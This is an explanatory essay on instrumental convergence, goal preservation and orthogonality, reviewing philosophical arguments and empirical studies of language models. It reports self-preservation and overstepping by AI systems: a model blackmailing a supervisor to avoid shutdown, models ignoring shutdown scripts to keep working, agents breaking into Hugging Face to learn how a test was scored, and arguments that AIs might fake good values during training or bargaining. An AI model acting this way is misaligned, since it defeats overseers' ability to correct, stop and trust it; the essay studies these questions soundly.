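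The article answers that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but not when the missing means is having the goal itself. In that case, the agent can fail only after it has dropped the goal, when the goal is no longer its own. The critic replied that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it later fails at a goal it still has.

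The critic seems right. If the pill instead disabled the robot's arms from Tuesday and left its goal alone, there would again be 2,000 paperclips on Friday, and on the article's own account taking it would normally be irrational. The two pills have the same effect on paperclips and differ only in whether the robot will still want more of them on Friday. A robot that cares about paperclips on Monday has no obvious reason to care about that difference.

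The reason Southan, Ward and Semler give for their exception would excuse too much. Someone who wants her children to inherit her house may need to sign a will. If she never signs, the house goes to somebody else after her death, when she no longer has any goals. She therefore never fails at a goal she has at the time, yet she has neglected the means to what she wanted. The same reasoning would excuse an AI that let someone destroy it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but a destroyed robot no longer has the goal of fetching coffee. Southan and his co-authors might accept that conclusion about AI, but the same conclusion about wills is harder to accept.

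Their view is more plausible for some goals than for others. Another of their characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. A commenter counted this as one failure, compared with none if she had kept the goal. Southan counted none either way, because she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, though he added that cake wasn't the best example for the argument. He is right if Ronya only wants to avoid falling short of whatever goals she has at the time. But if on Monday she wants to eat the cake, declining it on Tuesday goes against that.

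Another commenter wrote down two ways for an agent to score a possible future:

Σₜ V₀(*sₜ*) or Σₜ Vₜ(*sₜ*).

Here *sₜ* is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is how the agent values states now, and Vₜ is how it will value them at time *t*. If the robot uses V₀, refusing the pill scores 10,000 and accepting it scores 2,000. If it uses Vₜ, each staple it makes after the change counts too. If it can make 3,000 staples a day, accepting scores 2,000 + 4 × 3,000 = 14,000, so it takes the pill. But an agent that scored futures this way would want to switch to the easiest goal it could find, which is not really what people mean by pursuing a goal.

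Southan doesn't rely on the second formula. He says that abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anything, only that it doesn't dissatisfy anything. But an expected utility maximiser whose utility depends only on the number of paperclips must still refuse the pill, because it prefers 10,000 paperclips to 2,000 even if neither number counts as a failure. The timing problem is therefore a problem only for predictions about agents that pursue their goals in some looser way.

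Several commenters said that the argument applies only to a myopic AI, which looks no further than its next step, but Southan replied that myopia was irrelevant. One commenter did find a case where an agent that plans ahead has no reason to protect part of its goal. The AI wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and its best plan is to get materials and then make paperclips. If killing someone wouldn't let it make more paperclips at the second step, it will act the same way with or without the prohibition on killing, so it can drop the prohibition at the first step without doing any worse. A real AI would rarely be so sure about its later opportunities, so it would usually have a reason to keep the prohibition.

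### Would Gandhi take the pill?

Intuitions about such pills often come from human cases. Gandhi would surely refuse a pill that made him want to commit murder. Southan can explain this without saying that having a goal gives someone a reason to preserve it. Someone who believes murder is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a murderer, and losing a goal can make a person's life go worse. The instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on either reason, because it is meant to apply even to an AI with no moral beliefs or well-being.

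A commenter answered with the example of a pure egoist, who would refuse to become more altruistic even without thinking altruism was wrong. Southan agreed that an egoist might want to stay one. But he didn't think an egoist, an altruist, or an AI whose final goal is to destroy buildings should protect a goal just because it is theirs.

Another commenter argued that a goal you don't mind losing isn't really a goal. For example, if you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report but you have no desire to finish it, you are more or less lying. Southan, who defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, said he still needed to develop this issue and was writing a paper on it.

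People often drop intentions, such as a plan to see a film, and nobody thinks them irrational. If goals are like intentions, an agent can give one up without going against anything it cares about. But if having a goal includes caring whether the thing happens, an agent that knowingly takes a pill to remove the goal acts against something it cares about at the time.

### What the safety argument needs

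Bostrom wrote that convergent goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", which is a prediction about behaviour. According to the article's abstract, it is false that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. But the timing problem shows at most that rationality allows agents to drop their goals, not that they are likely to. You could stop wanting your savings and give them away tomorrow without violating means-rationality, but you probably won't.

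If rationality permits more than one way of valuing the future, knowing that an AI is rational isn't enough to predict that it will guard its goal. That prediction also depends on how the AI values the future. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 preprint, makes such a premise explicit in a similar argument about shutdown. An early shutdown leaves any goal that takes time less fully achieved, and the preprint separately assumes that the agent counts this as a loss. The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes also concerns agents that judge the future by their present desires.

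For real systems, the premise would have to come from how people build them. A commenter on LessWrong expected developers to build AI that judges the future by its present values, because people are roughly like that, current models seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that isn't. The commenter also cited the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that training may favour systems that fake good values, if faking is easier to learn than caring about what people want. Southan found the case plausible, but noted that it relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, since they wanted their claims to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien.

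Such an AI might behave well in training just to reach deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that it might also do so to keep training from modifying its goal. This doesn't depend on any norm of rationality, only on the AI caring during training about what happens afterwards. Developers may encourage that when they train systems to manage long projects.

The argument that advanced AI would be dangerous therefore depends on AIs tending to protect their goals, and whether trained systems do this is an empirical question. It also assumes those goals are bad. An AI that didn't resist changes to its goals would be easier for its developers to correct, but also easier for anyone else to corrupt. One commenter pointed out that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks includes goal drift among the dangers of AI, so an AI that starts with good goals and doesn't protect them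 could also become dangerous.

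## Can the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence both be true?

Bostrom's warning about AI rests on two theses that seem to conflict. If the orthogonality thesis is true, an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, most intelligent machines will tend to do some of the same things. Sharadin doubts that extreme resources promote most goals, but he also thinks it is too quick to conclude from orthogonality that nobody can say anything informative about what such machines would have reason to do.

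### Different goals, shared means

Orthogonality is about final goals, and convergence is about means. A short list of goals shows how they fit together:

| Final goal | Does staying on for another year help? | Do more computers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate as many digits of pi as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Win as many games of Go as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a beach free of litter for ten years | Yes | A little |
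| Answer one easy question in the next minute | No | No |
| Be switched off as soon as possible | No | Only if they speed things up |

Orthogonality implies that an AI of more or less any level of intelligence could have any of these five goals. Staying switched on helps with three of them, so it is a convergent means on this list. Both theses can therefore be true.

The two theses conflict only if instrumental convergence applies to every possible AI. Orthogonality allows for an AI whose only goal is to be switched off, and that AI would have no reason to stay on for another year. The same goes for any other means, because an agent could have the final goal of avoiding it. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. An agent whose only goal was that nobody ever press the button would have no reason to press it, even though the button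 seems to give everyone a reason to.

Bostrom avoids the conflict by claiming only that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He also allows exceptions to orthogonality, such as a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid.

Political philosophers have long combined the two ideas. John Rawls assumed that citizens would disagree about what makes a good life, but argued that they would all want certain "primary goods" anyway. Sharadin points out that Rawls and others used this kind of reasoning to reach hopeful conclusions, such as that people have reason to cooperate. Bostrom accepts that an AI calculating digits of pi might also cooperate with people while that was the best way to get more digits. But it would destroy people as soon as it expected that to produce more digits, because it never cared about them.

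### Where does "most" come from?

The figure of three out of five depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose we add ten more goals: to be switched off within one hour, within two hours, and so on up to ten. Staying on for another year now helps with only 3 of 15 goals. If we instead add the goals of calculating the digits of a hundred other numbers, it helps with 103 of 105. We could keep adding goals of either kind forever, so counting them can't show whether staying on helps with most goals.

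The orthogonality thesis doesn't provide the missing proportions, because it is only about what is possible. A person of any height can be a vegetarian, but tall people might still be more likely to be vegetarians than short people. Even if height made no difference, that wouldn't tell us how many people are vegetarians. The word "orthogonal" may suggest that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, but Bostrom's definition doesn't go that far. Even if they were uncorrelated, some goals could be far more common than others. Bostrom expected that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips.

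The claim that most agents will seek survival or power therefore needs another premise about how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every rearrangement of an agent's rewards and find that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. But Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and, as *The Veto Variable* points out, concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent choosing its own survival. Both premises are compatible with orthogonality, so we can't use orthogonality to choose between them.

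The premise can predict what real systems will do only if it is about how people build them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 preprint, calls the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic" because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption by treating what an agent knows as independent of what it wants. If intelligence and values develop together, a brilliant paperclip maximiser is less likely but could still be possible, and orthogonality requires only that possibility.

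### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise another objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Ratio*. They say the argument for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The argument they criticize combines orthogonality with what they call the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They discuss instrumental convergence but don't ask whether it is compatible with orthogonality.

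Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. But the argument is then invalid, because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence. They argue that this problem remains even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part, whereas the AI in the singularity claim has general intelligence as a whole.

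They then use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals, decide that some are silly or wrong, and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. An AI that far exceeded people in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

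Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would be dangerous if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it can't think about anything beyond the board. The chess computer in Omohundro's story becomes a threat only when it starts to think about its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why an AI that could widen its frame that far wouldn't go on to question its goal.

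To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it might have. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

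### Does the objection apply to convergence?

The objection applies in part. The claim that some means serve most goals doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is, since electricity is useful to a chess program whether or not the program can work that out. But the prediction that agents will pursue those means does depend on their intelligence. An AI can't try to prevent being switched off until it understands that this could happen and would stop it from winning. If any AI able to understand this would also question its goals and replace the bad ones, the prediction would apply to few dangerous agents. Orthogonality would then hold for narrow programs, and convergence would describe the behaviour of broader ones.

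But an AI can consider a wider range of means without questioning its ends, as Müller and Cannon's own illustration suggests. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general considers far more options than the soldier, but her goal is still to win the war.

When the article came out, a critic on the forum LessWrong asked why a purely instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize resources. Müller and Cannon replied that such an intelligence would be very limited, and that anything general enough to threaten humanity's existence would be too general for orthogonality to hold. Other critics suggested that people who seem to revise their deepest goals are really weighing some desires against others, or giving up something they wanted only as a means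 to something else. Müller and Cannon admitted that they had no theory of goals and could not say whether an agent needs some fixed goal by which to judge the rest.

That admission weakens Müller and Cannon's case considerably. If an agent can judge its goals only by something it already cares about, reflection could lead a person to give up counting sand but leave a paperclip maximiser as it was. A critic also pointed out that systematic reflection might lead an AI to conclusions hostile to people. Müller and Cannon replied that they were only testing the best argument for existential risk, not trying to show that there was none.

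### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within two months of publication. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a draft that he posted as a preprint, argues that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He considers four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals by reflecting on them:

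- It can't reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can.
- It can reflect but doesn't. He thinks it sometimes would, though nobody knows how often.
- It reflects but doesn't change its goals. He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- It changes its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve.

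His reason for expecting few changes is the usual argument for goal preservation, that an AI would judge any new goal by the one it already has. (Southan and his co-authors, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires it to keep that goal, but they don't claim that reflection would give it a better one.)

An evolutionary biologist asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. He answered that an AI that switched had never been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something more worthwhile. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have the kind of stable final goal that is in dispute.

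On the list of thoughts, Häggström distinguishes considering a claim from believing it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe that it is. He treats the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, the same way. If "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins, killing everyone without affecting that number has zero utility, so the program is right to reject the claim.

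This depends on defining "utility" by the program's own goal, whereas Müller and Cannon meant pleasure and pain. Häggström replies that, on their reading, the program could easily see that killing everyone would be bad, but that wouldn't matter to it because its goal is to win at Go.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but he thinks it would be imprudent to give it no chance. For example, someone who gives it a 20% chance of being true, and thinks it would make AI safe, should lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%.

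A superintelligence that acted on the true morality might still not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this morality might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström describes an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals, an idea suggested by Armstrong, who had defended a narrower version of orthogonality in *General Purpose Intelligence*. If orthogonality is true, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends at the same point. In an intermediate case, there might be a limited number of end points, some much better for people than others. Developers would then have to make sure an AI started near a good one.

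Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024) replies to Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still have no desire to do what they recommend. Dung grants that it could probably reconsider its goals, but thinks it might have no motive to change them. This reply also applies to the Tall Order.

Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Dung argues that internalism offers no protection against dangerous AI. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics could be completely unmoved by morality, but they say this professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. By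 the same reasoning, internalism allows that an AI could say killing was wrong and then kill everyone, and implies only that the AI hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but a weaker one to the claim that intelligence makes good behaviour likely. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, AI systems that become very intelligent may usually learn some morality on the way, though Dung would say they might still not care about it.

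Dung thinks that to refute orthogonality, one would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. He sees some evidence that they don't in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to do very well on almost any reward function, including a pointless one. But as Turner argued, the reward function isn't necessarily what the trained system aims for. Dung also leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward function could produce a system that is good at a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

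### Rewriting a goal in order to bargain

Häggström claimed that a superintelligence would keep its goals, with one exception for an AI that gains something from other agents by changing what it wants. He had already explored this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). The preprint was later published in *Philosophies* with "Strong" added before "Orthogonality Thesis" in the title.

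Suppose an AI wants paperclips and will get 10 if Alice cooperates but only 2 if she refuses. It promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 4 paperclips. Alice realises that the AI will have no reason to keep its promise once she has cooperated, so she refuses. Now suppose the AI first changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 20 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. She can now trust it, so she cooperates. The AI gives her the reward and ends up with 6 paperclips instead of 2, so the change was worthwhile even by its original goal.

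Whether a change is worth making depends on the situation, and becoming honest isn't always worthwhile. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who doesn't know only raids the fields. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 3 in a raid and 10 when the castle is destroyed, an AI that can't lie loses 5 on average, while one that everybody knows to be a liar always loses 3.

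A more intelligent AI should understand such situations better, so its goals would come to depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues consider three environments. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goals. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. In the third environment, many AIs have the same technology, any that fall slightly behind are destroyed, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Every survivor there would have given up almost all of its original goal in favour of whatever goal best influences the others. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function, although a mixture of aggressive and passive agents could also be stable.

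The bargaining cases count only against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. Miller and colleagues define the strong thesis as the claim that, in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that more or less any such combination is possible in at least one environment. Bostrom's claim that the combinations are possible "in principle" seems closer to the weak thesis.

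The cases also count against part of instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists keeping one's goal as a convergent means, but here it conflicts with two others on his list, survival and acquiring resources. Miller and colleagues accept that one could instead describe their cases as counterexamples to goal preservation. They present them as counterexamples to orthogonality because whether the AI changes its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is.

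The original goal may keep some influence even after several changes. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI now wants to get rid of the paperclips it was built to make. To prevent this, it should have made its first change only on the condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal. But other agents would then have less reason to trust it.

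Bargaining of this kind works only if other agents can tell what an AI wants. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would do even better if it could make others believe it had changed its goal when it hadn't. The prospect of bargaining is therefore a reason to expect some AIs to acquire good values and some to fake them.

The two theses are most compatible for an AI with no serious rivals. Miller and colleagues fully accept orthogonality for such an AI because it does not need to change its goals to bargain. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-total control.

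## What does the behaviour of current AI systems add?

Most of the arguments so far concern hypothetical agents, and several end with a call for evidence about the goals that training actually produces. Researchers have since tested whether language models resist shutdown and whether their choices fit a utility function. Philosophers have begun to debate what the results mean.

### Blackmail and maths problems

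In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues describe the scenario in a 2025 preprint.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic test in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, each of which the model had to request with a command. Partway through, the researchers announced that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between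 88% and 95% of the time.

The researchers had not yet told the models to put shutdown ahead of the maths. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok to comply even if this interrupted its task, its resistance fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

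Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reanalysed the experiment in a 2025 forum post. Resistance disappeared when they told three leading models that the way to allow their own shutdown was to keep requesting problems. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown would wipe the model so that a more capable one could replace it. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a desire to survive.

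That conclusion is plausible, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire to survive. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because it can't win games while unplugged, and a model that works around a shutdown to finish its maths problems is acting for the same kind of reason. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the thesis, in which an AI sometimes tries to stay on in order to complete its task.

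### Thorstad's four doubts

Thorstad sets out what he calls the Empirical Argument. It starts from the fact that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next step is that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will too. The last step is that they will do so even when continuing to operate would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects critics to accept all but the last step, and he gives four reasons why Schlatter's results don't support it.

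Thorstad first points out that the models did no harm by finishing some maths problems, so the results can't show what a model would do if carrying on would kill people. One can reply that no responsible researcher could run the experiment Thorstad wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint that reviews 19 studies, makes a similar point about dangerous capabilities in general. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The blackmail scenario also did involve harm, though only to a fictional person. Still, the difficulty of getting evidence is not itself evidence, and the harmlessness of the maths tasks is Thorstad's strongest objection.

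His second reason is that Schlatter and colleagues ran a single study of a single task. There is now a much broader study, *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, with 63,000 tests on seven newer models. The researchers replayed recorded software work to a model, inserted a request to stop, and let the model check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in records of real developers' conversations.

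The researchers had also run the first two sets without any way to check who was asking. The command-line results show how much this mattered:

| Model | Didn't comply, could check the request | Didn't comply, couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
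| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Some of the refusals in the right-hand column were probably sensible. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests, Gemini obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none, so a model that stops for anyone isn't obviously safer. But doubt about who was asking doesn't explain everything. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. The commonest stated reason there, in 26% of cases, was that the task came first. (Another AI model sorted the reasons, and what a model says about its motives may not be accurate.)

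So the behaviour occurs in more than one task, but it is rare when a model can verify the order. The tests begin only once the request has arrived, so a model that had manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as perfectly compliant, as the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't look for goals that models might have picked up in training.

Thorstad's third reason is that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models, which already had a reputation for being unsafe. That is true of the results after the researchers asked the models to comply. Before that request, the three most capable models all resisted most of the time, which is worrying if developers don't always remember to ask. And as in Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe might need only one bad system. *ShutdownMod*, however, gives no sign that resistance grows with ability. Qwen 3.8 27B,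 a fairly small model, had the highest rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets of tasks when they could check the request.

The last reason is that clearer instructions, like Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, make the resistance go away. But an instruction changes a model's behaviour only if the model gives weight to instructions, and people who fear catastrophe doubt that advanced AI will. They can add that somebody has to foresee each conflict and write the right instruction in advance. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post that favours the explanation from unclear instructions, nonetheless reports that explicit warnings didn't stop the behaviour in the blackmail experiments.

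Thorstad can accept most of this. He argued that an agent's preferences may change once someone asks it to stop, as his dog's do, and the instruction experiments show o3 and GPT-5 behaving that way. This is good evidence about current models, but weaker evidence about whether more capable ones will also put instructions first. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, rightly cautions that the experiments show such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

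### Was the Hugging Face attack power-seeking?

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' agents gained access that nobody had given them. The best known was an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), written for the research nonprofit METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their cybersecurity test was scored.

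The agents seem to have sought access to another company's systems as a means to their task. They were trying to score well, and the access seemed likely to help by showing them how the scoring worked. This kind of behaviour is to be expected if Bostrom's thesis is true, and the incident is a much more serious example of it than a hide-and-seek agent locking up the blocks.

It also weakens Thorstad's hope that language models will behave better than simpler systems because they understand what people want. These agents could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's systems is wrong, but they did it anyway. Carlsmith's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it fits the case better.

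But the agents weren't trying to gain lasting control over anyone, so the attack is an example of what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They also don't seem to have been especially protective of themselves. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm, and one tried an experiment that would make it fail individually. That doesn't refute instrumental convergence, since an agent that cares about a shared goal may not need to succeed itself, but it does show that one can't assume an agent's main concern will be its own survival.

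Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her judgement depends on what one thinks the remaining steps are. The evidence also has a weakness, because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search the records, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

METR has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The findings would bear directly on the dispute between Thorstad and his opponents, which is largely about what goals training produces and how strong they are.

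### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can now also measure the coherence claim, at least roughly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes can include any detail, but because they fixed the list beforehand, the models could have failed the test.

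They put each question in both orders many times and recorded how often the model chose each option. They then looked for the utilities that best explained these frequencies, treating the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On this model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area of the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

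A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible results. In questions with free-form answers, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

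Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, and this preference didn't grow with model size. Larger models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, although there were exceptions. This supports Thorstad's view that an agent can want resources and still have scruples about how it gets them, but only to the extent that questionnaire answers predict behaviour.

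The test closest to goal preservation is less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models' preferences were more strongly against such reversals, especially when the original preference was strong. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models also expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals. Southan may be right that rationality permits an agent to drop its goals, but these models' answers favour keeping them. Mazeika and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes.

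### What the tests leave out

The tests provide little evidence about whether the models' preferences are complete. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album will also name one if no other reply is allowed. Revealing the gap in their preferences would take the extra-dollar test. *Mind the Gap* (2026) partly addresses this problem by letting models answer that two actions are equal or that it depends, but it leaves those answers out when it ranks the models' values.

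*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests all four axioms, but it counts a model's preferences as complete if the model picks the same option when the order changes. An agent with incomplete preferences could pass by always picking the same option, and an indifferent agent that tossed a coin could fail even though its preferences are complete. For continuity and independence, the researchers instruct the model to maximise money. A good score on those tests shows that the model can follow that instruction, but isn't evidence that its own preferences obey the axioms.

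Another preprint, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), handles indifference better because it uses the probability that a model gives to each answer. An indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each answer a probability of one half. The preprint also proposes a measure of whether adding a third option changes the relative odds of choosing the first two. Requiring that these odds stay the same is similar to, but stricter than, the first assumption in Thornley's theorems. The results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes.

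The most direct challenge to Mazeika and colleagues is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a September 2026 preprint by Chawla, Thompson and Young. They asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people a runaway car might kill. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

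A model with a single ranking, whose answers vary only because of random noise, should pick A over C at least 80% of the time if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. In nearly every case they examined, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this pattern than a single ranking could produce. They propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Bales's company board works the same way. Each director's ranking is transitive, but a model that picked a director at random for each question would choose X over Y more than half the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X.

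The challenge is a little weaker than it looks, because the rule assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The model will choose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C only 74%, which breaks the rule even though there is a single ranking. But no choice of variances can produce a full cycle like the one about the athlete.

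Several rankings in a model's answers don't necessarily mean that it has several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues' method found about five rankings in one model's answers about city populations, which have only one correct order, so some of what the method detects is presumably guesswork. They also tested fairly small models, while Mazeika and colleagues claimed that coherence grows with size. Nobody has yet settled whether the largest systems have coherent values.

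Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, assess coherence by measuring how much of a model's error is erratic, meaning that its wrong answers vary between attempts, rather than the same each time. They tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The erratic share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were less erratic on easy questions but, if anything, more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

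The "incoherence" that Hägele and colleagues describe doesn't violate the axioms, because an agent with perfectly coherent preferences will still guess when it doesn't know the answer. But it matters for the danger, because they expect failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The Hugging Face attack fits that prediction poorly, since the agents kept at it for days. One possible explanation is that many agents were checking and correcting one another. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made a model's errors less erratic.
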